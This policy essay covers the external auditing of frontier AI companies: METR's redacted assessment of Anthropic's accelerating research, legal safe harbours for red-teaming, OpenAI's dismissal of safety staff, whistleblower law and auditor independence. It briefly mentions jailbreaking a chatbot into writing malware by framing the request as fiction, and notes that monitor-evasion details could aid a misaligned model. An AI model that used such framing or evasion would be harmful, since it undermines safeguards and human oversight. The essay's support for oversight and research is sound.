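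*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access to data "unprecedented". METR saw measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had reached no conclusion by then, so it had nothing to publish except that the check had been dropped.

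Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

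Anthropic let METR share these conclusions freely, but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The table shows how the effect of these redactions differs by conclusion.

| Conclusion | What readers can examine | What readers have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | A benchmark index that includes unreleased models | Estimates of algorithmic progress and other supporting measures |
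| AI causes most of the current acceleration | Some remarks by staff and informal polls | Most of METR's reasons |
| No obvious bottleneck lies ahead | The conclusion | The details of possible bottlenecks and the forecasts |

Readers can test the first conclusion to some extent. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. A sceptic can use these details to argue for a lower number, but most readers saw far fewer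 of them. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, and left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

A sceptic has much less evidence to examine for the second conclusion. Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Some evidence is public, including informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, and a researcher who works faster may still have to wait for a training run.

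This gap matters for Anthropic's safety policy. By Cotra's account, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. Outsiders can use the index to argue about the speed, but most of the evidence about the cause is hidden. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In this case, the redactions did not leave the public with a more reassuring answer than the company's own.

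Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs speed up, but he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The reason for the cuts is plausible. Rivals would most like to have estimates of algorithmic progress, and anyone worried about a race should not want them to spread. The estimates are also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell whether the company cared more about the race or about its lead, because it would have made the same cuts either way. But it didn't suppress the main finding, even though that finding was uncomfortable for a company that had just called for AI development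 to slow down.

### Where the private and public versions differed

METR's companion review shows what an auditor can add by reading the private version of a company's report. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the version that METR read in confidence. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

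The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate, but few readers would have guessed that the margin was so small or that the company thought it might already have passed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An auditor would have needed the private report to know that the wording needed correcting, and the right to publish to correct it publicly.

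An earlier review shows how to prevent a company's corrections from hiding the original problem. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its evidence did not adequately support the company's claim of very low risk. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests.

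Anthropic planned to revise its report. METR published an updated review alongside its original one and recommended that readers use the original, which described the report as METR had first received it. A charter could give every auditor the right to do the same. Otherwise a company could show its auditors a draft, fix the problems they found, and publish the corrected report with a review that mentions none of them. Readers would get a better report but would not learn how good the first draft was.

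In that review, METR worked from evidence that Anthropic had left out of the public report, but noted that it had not judged whether leaving it out was appropriate. In such cases, nobody outside the company has assessed the decision to withhold. An auditor is well suited to assess it, because it has read the material and the secrets are not its own. A charter could call for the auditor's opinion on each important redaction, even if the company makes the final decision.

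### How a limits statement changes the conclusion

Readers can use a limits statement to judge how far to rely on an audit, as they would a financial auditor's qualified opinion. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A reader could therefore treat the published evidence as nearly complete. By contrast, METR warned in its assessment of Anthropic that most of the best evidence was missing.

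Suppose a company began using 12 new models internally last year and claims that it finished safety testing each one before putting it into use. An auditor reports finding no violation. A reader who sees only that will probably assume the auditor checked all 12. A limits statement would tell the reader that the auditor asked for records on all 12 models but received only nine, because the company refused to share the other three, which concerned an unannounced product. The reader would then know that the audit supports the claim for nine models and leaves it untested for the rest.

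If the reader thinks each model had a 10% chance of a violation, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one violation among all 12 was 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, before the audit. Afterward, only the three models with withheld records are in doubt, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so the reader has learned a lot. But the company chose which records to withhold. If the reader suspects that it held back the bad ones and puts the chance for each of the three at 30%, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The reader has then learned very little from the audit, although the auditor's main sentence hasn't changed.

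The result would be different if the auditor had read all 12 sets of records and the company had only stopped it from publishing details of three. The auditor could then write that the unpublished details don't affect its conclusion, and a reader who trusted the auditor could accept the claim for all 12. A limits statement should therefore list what the company withheld from the auditor separately from what it withheld only from the public.

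Even a well-designed limits statement can be hard to write. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what it had agreed to remove, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A company with the right to redact any non-public information could remove such a table too, so a charter should exempt the limits statement from redaction, except for details that would reveal the secret itself. Auditors also have a reason to word these statements gently. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

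### Does the evidence itself have to be public?

A limits statement shows readers how much they are taking on trust, but they still have to trust the auditor's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this isn't good enough for risks from losing control of AI. An ordinary auditor compares a company's conduct with a standard. Cotra thinks no such standard exists yet for these risks, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might undermine human control, and companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about the same company.

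She concludes from this that outside investigators should behave more like scientists than auditors. They should form hypotheses about the risk, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could check their judgement on difficult questions.

She expects three benefits. Companies would learn useful details about their competitors' safety practices, which are hard to discuss in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain less from speed, could help set standards. And outsiders could tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient auditor.

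METR's assessment of Anthropic came six weeks after Cotra published this, and it is a good example of the problem she describes. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. If people with full access disagree, METR's figure of 80% is one of several reasonable readings, and outside researchers can't test it against the evidence.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) draws a related distinction in its title and discusses how to ensure that outside evaluators' access produces useful results. A company can easily announce how many desks and laptops it provides, but these matter to the public only if the auditors produce something others can use. Anthropic's access terms are more generous than OpenAI's, yet readers of METR's November assessment could check less than half of the most important evidence.

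The main objection to Cotra's case is that companies want to keep some information secret from competitors. The first benefit she lists is that competitors learn from one another, and Anthropic redacted evidence to prevent that. But the two positions mostly concern different information. Cotra's examples are practical safety work, such as alignment training and monitoring, where everyone gains if rivals copy a good method. Anthropic was protecting evidence about how quickly it improves its models and why. Cotra's case is strong for safety work but much weaker for evidence like Anthropic's, which auditors need to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research.

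Security is another objection, since a detailed account of how to evade a monitor could help an attacker or a misaligned model that reads it. But this risk usually justifies only a delay in publishing those details.

Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. She worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for which METR and Redwood Research described their methods but did not release their prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she can. The incident was over, and the investigators were mostly reading records of what AI agents had done, so the report may have been easier to publish than a study of a company's research methods.

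Companies could also publish more without giving away their methods. The benchmark index, for example, showed the rate of improvement without explaining how Anthropic achieved it. A charter could make redactions expire after, say, 18 months unless the company gave a specific reason to extend them. Details of an old training run will usually help a competitor less than details of the current one. Once the redactions expired, outside researchers could check whether the auditor had interpreted the evidence well. Their findings would come too late to influence decisions about the models audited, but would help people decide how far to trust the auditor next time.

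A company could also show the full evidence to a few more people in confidence. On 4 December White told the UK committee that withholding the redacted material was a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), accepted the same day that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, but pointed out that this didn't prevent Anthropic from sharing it with a parliamentary committee in confidence. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the full report.

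Byrne, who asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, has a good answer to the reason Anthropic gave, because a committee of MPs is not a rival developer. But each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and politicians may need expert help to judge estimates of algorithmic progress. A second evaluation organisation, bound by the same confidentiality as METR, might be a better choice. It could say publicly whether it would have reached the same conclusions, so readers would no longer depend on one team's judgement.

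## What protects auditors, and the staff who talk to them, from retaliation?

A company that dislikes an auditor's report can end the auditor's access, or let the contract run out and give its next model to another auditor. It can ban the auditor's accounts, stop any payments, or sue for breach of confidence or of its terms of service. It can also punish its own employees who helped the auditor.

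The kind of retaliation an auditor has most reason to fear depends on how the auditor works. An academic who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account has no contract to lose, but may need that account for years of other research. An embedded auditor is unlikely to face a hacking claim, because the company gave it access. It has more reason to fear a lawsuit over confidential information, or not being invited back. For example, OpenAI could respond to a critical report from Transluce by letting their arrangement lapse without giving a reason.

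### The legal risks of testing in good faith

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot will help a criminal write malware. She uses an ordinary paid account, disguises her request as a scene in a novel, and gets working code. She runs it on an isolated computer and tells the company what she found. She has done no harm, but in the United States she has taken three legal risks.

The most obvious risk is a claim for breach of contract. The terms of service probably forbid what the auditor did, so the company can close her account and might sue.

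**Computer-misuse law** is less clear. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they were given. A company could argue that an auditor did this by using her account for a forbidden purpose. She could reply that she only typed words into a product she had paid for.

The anti-circumvention law in section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. Whether a chatbot's safety filter counts as such a protection is debatable, but few academics can afford to argue the point in court.

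*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes these risks and adds that some violations of each statute are crimes. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also may not cover research on problems other than security, such as whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

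"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" describes retaliation by AI companies that consists mainly of account bans. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withholds most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. It does describe one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. The paper's closest example to a legal threat is OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, in which the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

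This evidence comes from the researchers' own circle, and the artist, Reid Southen, is one of the paper's co-authors. The researchers also point out that they spoke only to people who had gone ahead with safety research. The sample left out anyone the risks had deterred, so the evidence may understate the problem.

### The safe harbour proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. One is a **legal safe harbour**, a promise not to sue or threaten anyone whose good-faith research follows the company's published rules. The company would treat the research as authorised under computer-misuse law, make no anti-circumvention claim, and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

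Under a **technical safe harbour**, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer an appeal after a suspension, restore accounts it had closed by mistake, and not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. Researchers need this as well as a promise not to sue, because that promise alone would not stop the company from closing their accounts.

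The technical part is harder to run, because a researcher and a criminal may type the same request. One solution is to let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues concede that a company could choose only a few partners and leave out its critics. A company could instead correct mistakes afterwards through an appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. That requires less trust at the start, but a researcher could lose weeks of work while she waits.

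In response to an early draft of a paper by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The researchers still found the scope somewhat ambiguous. A journalist or a small nonprofit, for example, might not count as academic.

As of March 2024, the safe harbours at Anthropic and Meta covered only traditional security problems, such as someone breaking into another user's account. Both companies also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The malware researcher would therefore have had some protection at OpenAI if she worked at a university, but probably none at Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the company is not the only judge of good faith. They are right, because a company that has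 just been embarrassed by a disclosure is badly placed to judge the motives of whoever made it.

### What if the testing does real harm?

A safe harbour could leave people without a remedy if a test goes wrong. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal other customers' conversations. If the company has promised never to sue researchers, it might have no claim against one who downloads 10,000 conversations or posts the prompt online the same day.

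Longpre and colleagues would address this by protecting only researchers who follow good practice. Researchers would have to stay within the systems the company had opened to testing, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or destroying data. If they came across private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also have to keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who downloaded 10,000 strangers' conversations, instead of stopping after seeing one, would lose her protection.

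These conditions apply to a researcher's conduct, not her identity, so a court can check afterwards whether she met them. A criminal who breaks them gets no protection by calling himself a researcher. The customers whose conversations leaked would also keep their own legal rights, since a company can waive only its own claims.

Conditions are even more justified for auditors with deep access, who could do far more damage than someone with an ordinary account. But the company should have to write the conditions down in advance. If it could add rules after reading the auditor's report, it could nearly always write one that the auditor had broken.

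### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees to explain how things work, and those employees have more to lose. In early October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the company's technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

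OpenAI said the three safety researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that it had dismissed them after "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

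The researchers gave their side in a four-page letter and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, and that it had not told him what he had said wrong, or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

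Wang wrote that OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT department had not acted when she asked it to remove that access.

It is unclear how far OpenAI's complaint concerns METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company did not link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the mishandling "went beyond" the three employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment to NPR.

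Outsiders can't decide between the two accounts, and both could be partly true. Korbak may have told METR something that he thought the investigation required and that OpenAI considered off limits. Employers often have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public, including the privacy of the people concerned. But if Korbak's account is correct, OpenAI withheld the details even from him, which privacy doesn't explain. Balesni publicly invited the company to put its concerns to the three in writing, and predicted that it would not.

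Whoever is right, OpenAI's staff know that the company dismissed the person it had assigned to talk to auditors, and they don't know what he did wrong. So a cautious engineer who gets a call from an auditor will probably say less than the rules allow. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, the company says it does not "terminate employees for raising concerns". That would reassure someone who wants to complain about a model, but it gives little guidance to someone who only has to answer an auditor's questions.

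The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end the work, and in November it named METR as one of its four assessors. The fear about access is harder to check because nobody knows what terms OpenAI would otherwise have offered. Its agreement with Apollo Research, which lets Apollo speak freely only to approved employees, is equally consistent with an attempt to restrict access and an honest attempt to make the rules clearer. Approved employees at least know that they may talk to Apollo. But Korbak was an official contact too, so approval protects staff only if they also know what they may say.

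### Who is covered by whistleblower law?

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites an estimate that whistleblowers reveal 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. But most of these laws concern a worker and an employer, and an outside auditor doesn't work for the company it audits.

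California's SB 53, a frontier AI law the state adopted in September 2025, protects only employees. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that it covers only those responsible for assessing or managing AI risks. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but an engineer who noticed a problem might not. Ganz and Koch also criticise the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, arising in one of several listed ways.

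**The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act** would cover more people, but it is only a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and BillTrack50's record from a year later lists no action after its referral to a committee. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they would need to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. A company could not use a non-disclosure agreement against them, and those who won their case could get their jobs back with double back pay.

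None of this would help most auditors. The bill before the U.S. Congress defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. METR takes no money from Anthropic, which makes it more independent but also means that Anthropic doesn't count as its staff's employer. Even if Anthropic paid METR, the staff would still be METR's employees. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that this definition excludes some of the people best placed to notice that a company has misreported its test results. They propose protecting anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement, and letting organisations, as well as individuals, bring claims.

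Whistleblower law offers good precedents for protecting auditors and the staff who talk to them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under it, many of them because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered contractors' employees. But auditors need protection from the client as well as from their own employer, so Gitau and colleagues want to widen the definition of employer to include any organisation that can influence the person's work through a written contract.

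**The EU's Whistleblower Directive** is broader. It protects people who learn of certain breaches of EU law through their work, including the self-employed and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It would probably cover an audit firm that the company pays. Coverage is less certain for an unpaid auditor such as METR, which isn't obviously a contractor or supplier. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, about twice the length of Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI.

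| Law | Status | Company employees | Staff of an outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Those who assess or manage AI risks | Not covered |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill before Congress | Covered, including former employees | Not covered, as Gitau and colleagues read it |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force | Covered | Probably covered if the company pays the auditor, less certain if not |

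These laws also leave gaps for employees who talk to auditors. The federal bill protects reports to a supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress, but not reports to METR. It also protects people who assist an investigation connected with such a report, but an inquiry the company commissioned might not qualify. Gitau and colleagues propose also protecting anyone who lawfully helps another protected person make a disclosure. If auditors were also protected, this might cover an employee in Korbak's position.

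His best argument in public could even count against him in court, because employers sometimes argue that an employee who raises a problem as part of the job isn't blowing the whistle. US states differ on whether the law protects such "duty speech". Ganz and Koch want legislators to protect it explicitly, because finding and reporting problems is a safety researcher's job.

Whistleblower law also leaves a gap around publication, because it mostly protects confidential reports to authorities, while auditors usually report publicly. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if other channels had failed or the danger was serious and imminent. Ganz and Koch, writing in the same month, advise against asking for this in the United States because it has no precedent there. Koch co-wrote both papers, so the difference probably reflects doubt about what Congress would accept. Much of what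 auditors find also breaks no law, though it may be important. For example, a company's monitors might miss a third of the harmful actions in a test.

### What an anti-retaliation clause could say

A charter could cover the people these laws leave out. In plain words, its clause on retaliation might read as follows:

1. We will give an auditor 60 days' written notice before we end or reduce its access. If we have evidence of a security breach, we may suspend access to the affected systems at once, for up to ten working days.
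2. We will give specific reasons in writing whenever we end, reduce or decline to renew access. The auditor may publish them after removing any secrets.
3. Access will last at least 12 months and will include new models that we start using during that time.
4. We will not sue auditors, ban their accounts or withhold models because of an honest finding, even if it turns out to be wrong. This does not protect statements that the auditor knew to be false, or deliberate breaches of the agreed confidentiality rules.
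5. Our employees may answer auditors' questions on the subjects we have agreed. We will tell them in writing what they may not share, and we will not punish an honest answer within those rules.
6. If we want to dismiss or discipline someone who has helped an auditor in the past 90 days, we will first give that person written reasons, and a committee of the board must approve them.

The numbers are illustrative, but the clause would need all six parts. Without a minimum term, for instance, the company could give the required notice and still drop every critical auditor two months after its report. Payment needs a separate guarantee, since an auditor that loses its income can't make much use of its access.

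The fourth part protects honest findings even when they are wrong, because auditors sometimes have to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence. If they were liable for every mistake, they would leave out anything they could not prove. The company could still publish a rebuttal or sue an auditor who sold its secrets.

The sixth part borrows from a proposal in both whistleblower papers that courts should presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected disclosure, unless the employer shows that it had another reason. If this rule applied to an auditor who publishes every quarter, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, four 90-day periods would cover 360 days of the year, and the company would nearly always have to justify ending the arrangement. A duty to give reasons for ending an auditor's access is probably enough. The presumption suits employees better because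 they have more at stake and usually help auditors only occasionally.

To avoid being tied to an incompetent auditor for the minimum term, a company could reserve the right to end the arrangement early for listed causes, such as a serious security failure or work that an independent reviewer finds to be below an agreed standard. The company would have to prove the cause, which would make it difficult to dismiss an auditor just for an unwelcome report.

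In *Letter to OpenAI*, U.S. senators pointed out that OpenAI's code of conduct requires its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI follows the same practices itself.

The fifth and sixth parts would have required OpenAI to tell Korbak in advance what he could not share with METR, and to give him written reasons before dismissing him. OpenAI could still have dismissed him for breaking a clear rule, and his colleagues would have known which rule to follow.

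No clause can prevent every form of retaliation. A company may take longer to answer requests, send junior staff to meetings, or stop sharing information informally. Auditors could at least record how long each request took and publish the averages. Readers would then have good reason to ask why if replies took three days before a critical report and three weeks after it.

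## How can auditors stay independent of the companies they audit?

If a company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides the next year whether to rehire it, the auditor has a reason to please the company from the start. The company can therefore get a gentler report without threatening anyone.

Suppose two auditors find the same borderline weakness in an AI company's monitoring. One calls it serious, so the company has to delay a launch, while the other calls it minor. The company will probably prefer the more lenient auditor next time, perhaps because it honestly believes that auditor's judgement was better.

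If companies drop strict auditors more often than lenient ones, lenient auditors gradually do more of the audits, even if every auditor reports exactly what it thinks. In a hypothetical market of 100 audit contracts, strict auditors start with half. Each year companies drop 40% of the strict auditors and 10% of the lenient ones, and pick replacements at random from equal numbers of each kind. The strict auditors' share falls until it settles at 20 contracts, when companies drop and hire eight auditors of each kind a year. Auditors who notice the pattern also have a reason to become more lenient.

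### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct evidence on this conflict comes from a two-year randomised experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and send the readings to the regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably reported some readings they hadn't taken.

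The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
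- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut false reporting by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if the regulator learned the truth.

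Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests the main problem was how plants hired and paid auditors rather than a shortage of honest ones.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could still bribe an auditor who was paid a higher fee. If the readings were checked but plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings.

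They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The comparison wasn't an experiment, but it fits the same explanation.

### What could carry over to AI

The Gujarat reform was designed for hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier AI and few organisations can audit them. If a company needs an auditor who understands cyberattacks, perhaps three organisations qualify and one of them has a conflict of interest. An independent body could still choose at random between the other two. This would stop the company from picking the friendlier one, although both auditors might expect to work with the company again soon.

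Ending AI companies' power to decide who audits them may matter more than changing who pays the auditors. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, but each needs the company's permission to do further work. Brundage and colleagues note that compulsory audits and standard terms partly relieve the pressure this creates in other industries. Paying auditors from a central fund would not relieve it if companies could still decide whom to let in.

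Re-checks could carry over quite well from factory audits to AI audits. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 transcripts of AI agents at work and reports four serious incidents. A second auditor could read a random 200 of them and compare its results with the first auditor's. An AI company can save the exact version of a model, so both auditors can test the same thing, whereas a factory's emissions can change between visits.

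The re-checks do not have to be frequent. Suppose that softening a report would gain an auditor $250,000 in expected future work, and that getting caught would cost it $2 million in lost business elsewhere. If a re-check always exposes a softened report, the auditor can expect to earn more by reporting honestly once the chance of a re-check exceeds one in eight. But there may be only five large AI audits a year, so repeating part of every audit would be better than repeating all of one.

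Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy. The engineering colleges could measure the same pollutants at the same outlet, but no instrument can check METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research. A bonus for matching a second auditor's estimate would reward each auditor for guessing what the other would say. Re-checks are still useful if the second team works separately and publishes its own estimate, but a difference between the two estimates would not prove that either team was biased.

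Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant and cut off its water and electricity for failing to submit an audit, powers that a voluntary charter wouldn't provide. Duflo and colleagues think plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. An honest audit of an AI company may change less if nobody can penalise the company for what the auditor finds.

### Who could pay the auditors?

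AI auditors currently rely on donations and on payments from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit will end up rubber-stamping those companies' work, which they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. The table shows the alternatives they list, along with the philanthropic and public funding that some evaluators already receive.

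| Who pays | Why it might help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies, through a pooled fund or levy | No company sets its own auditor's fee | The companies together might starve the fund or influence its managers |
| Insurers | They lose money if an auditor understates a risk they cover | They have less reason to care about harm their policies exclude |
| Business customers in high-stakes sectors | They want to know whether the product is reliable | They may not care how the company uses models internally |
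| Philanthropists | The company pays no fee | Donors may own shares in AI companies |
| Governments | Companies don't control the budget | Ministers can cut the budget or may favour national companies |

Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because they gain from accurate findings. That argument is good for common losses, such as a customer's damaged files, but weaker for a catastrophe that would cost far more than any policy pays out, because the insurer's loss stops at the policy limit.

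A pooled fund would need only a small levy. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue that paid 0.1% would contribute $20 million, enough for 20 audits at AAL-2 if each cost $1 million. The number of people able to do the audits would be a more immediate limit than money. Companies could set up such a fund voluntarily, but they should commit money for several years and give up any say in how the fund distributes it. Otherwise a company could respond to a critical report by cutting its contribution the next year.

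Some evaluators treat philanthropic funding as a safeguard. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it relies on donations to ensure its independence. Donations free an evaluator from the company's fees, but Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Disclosing those stakes would be an easy remedy. Donors with large stakes could also give through funds they don't control.

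Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model, because the evidence on alternatives is limited and nobody knows which would suit frontier AI. A charter could still require the parties to agree, before work starts, on a fee that covers the cost of the work, and it could forbid any bonus for a favourable result. Gujarat's auditors charged so little that readers should have doubted their reports, and readers would have the same reason to doubt an unusually cheap AI audit.

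### Rotation, cooling-off periods and outside business

Gujarat used a popular remedy, limiting auditors to three years at each plant, but false reporting was still widespread. An auditor who had to leave one plant could still use a reputation for leniency to find work at the next. Rotation is also more disruptive in AI, where an embedded team may need months to understand a company's systems. If only four auditors are qualified, each will soon return to the same company anyway. Rotating the person who leads the audit would keep most of the team's knowledge while limiting how close any one auditor gets to the company.

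People also move between AI companies and auditors. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of completing an audit of that company required by state law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis (*AB 1405*, 2025). Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so that people who have just left a company also don't immediately audit it.

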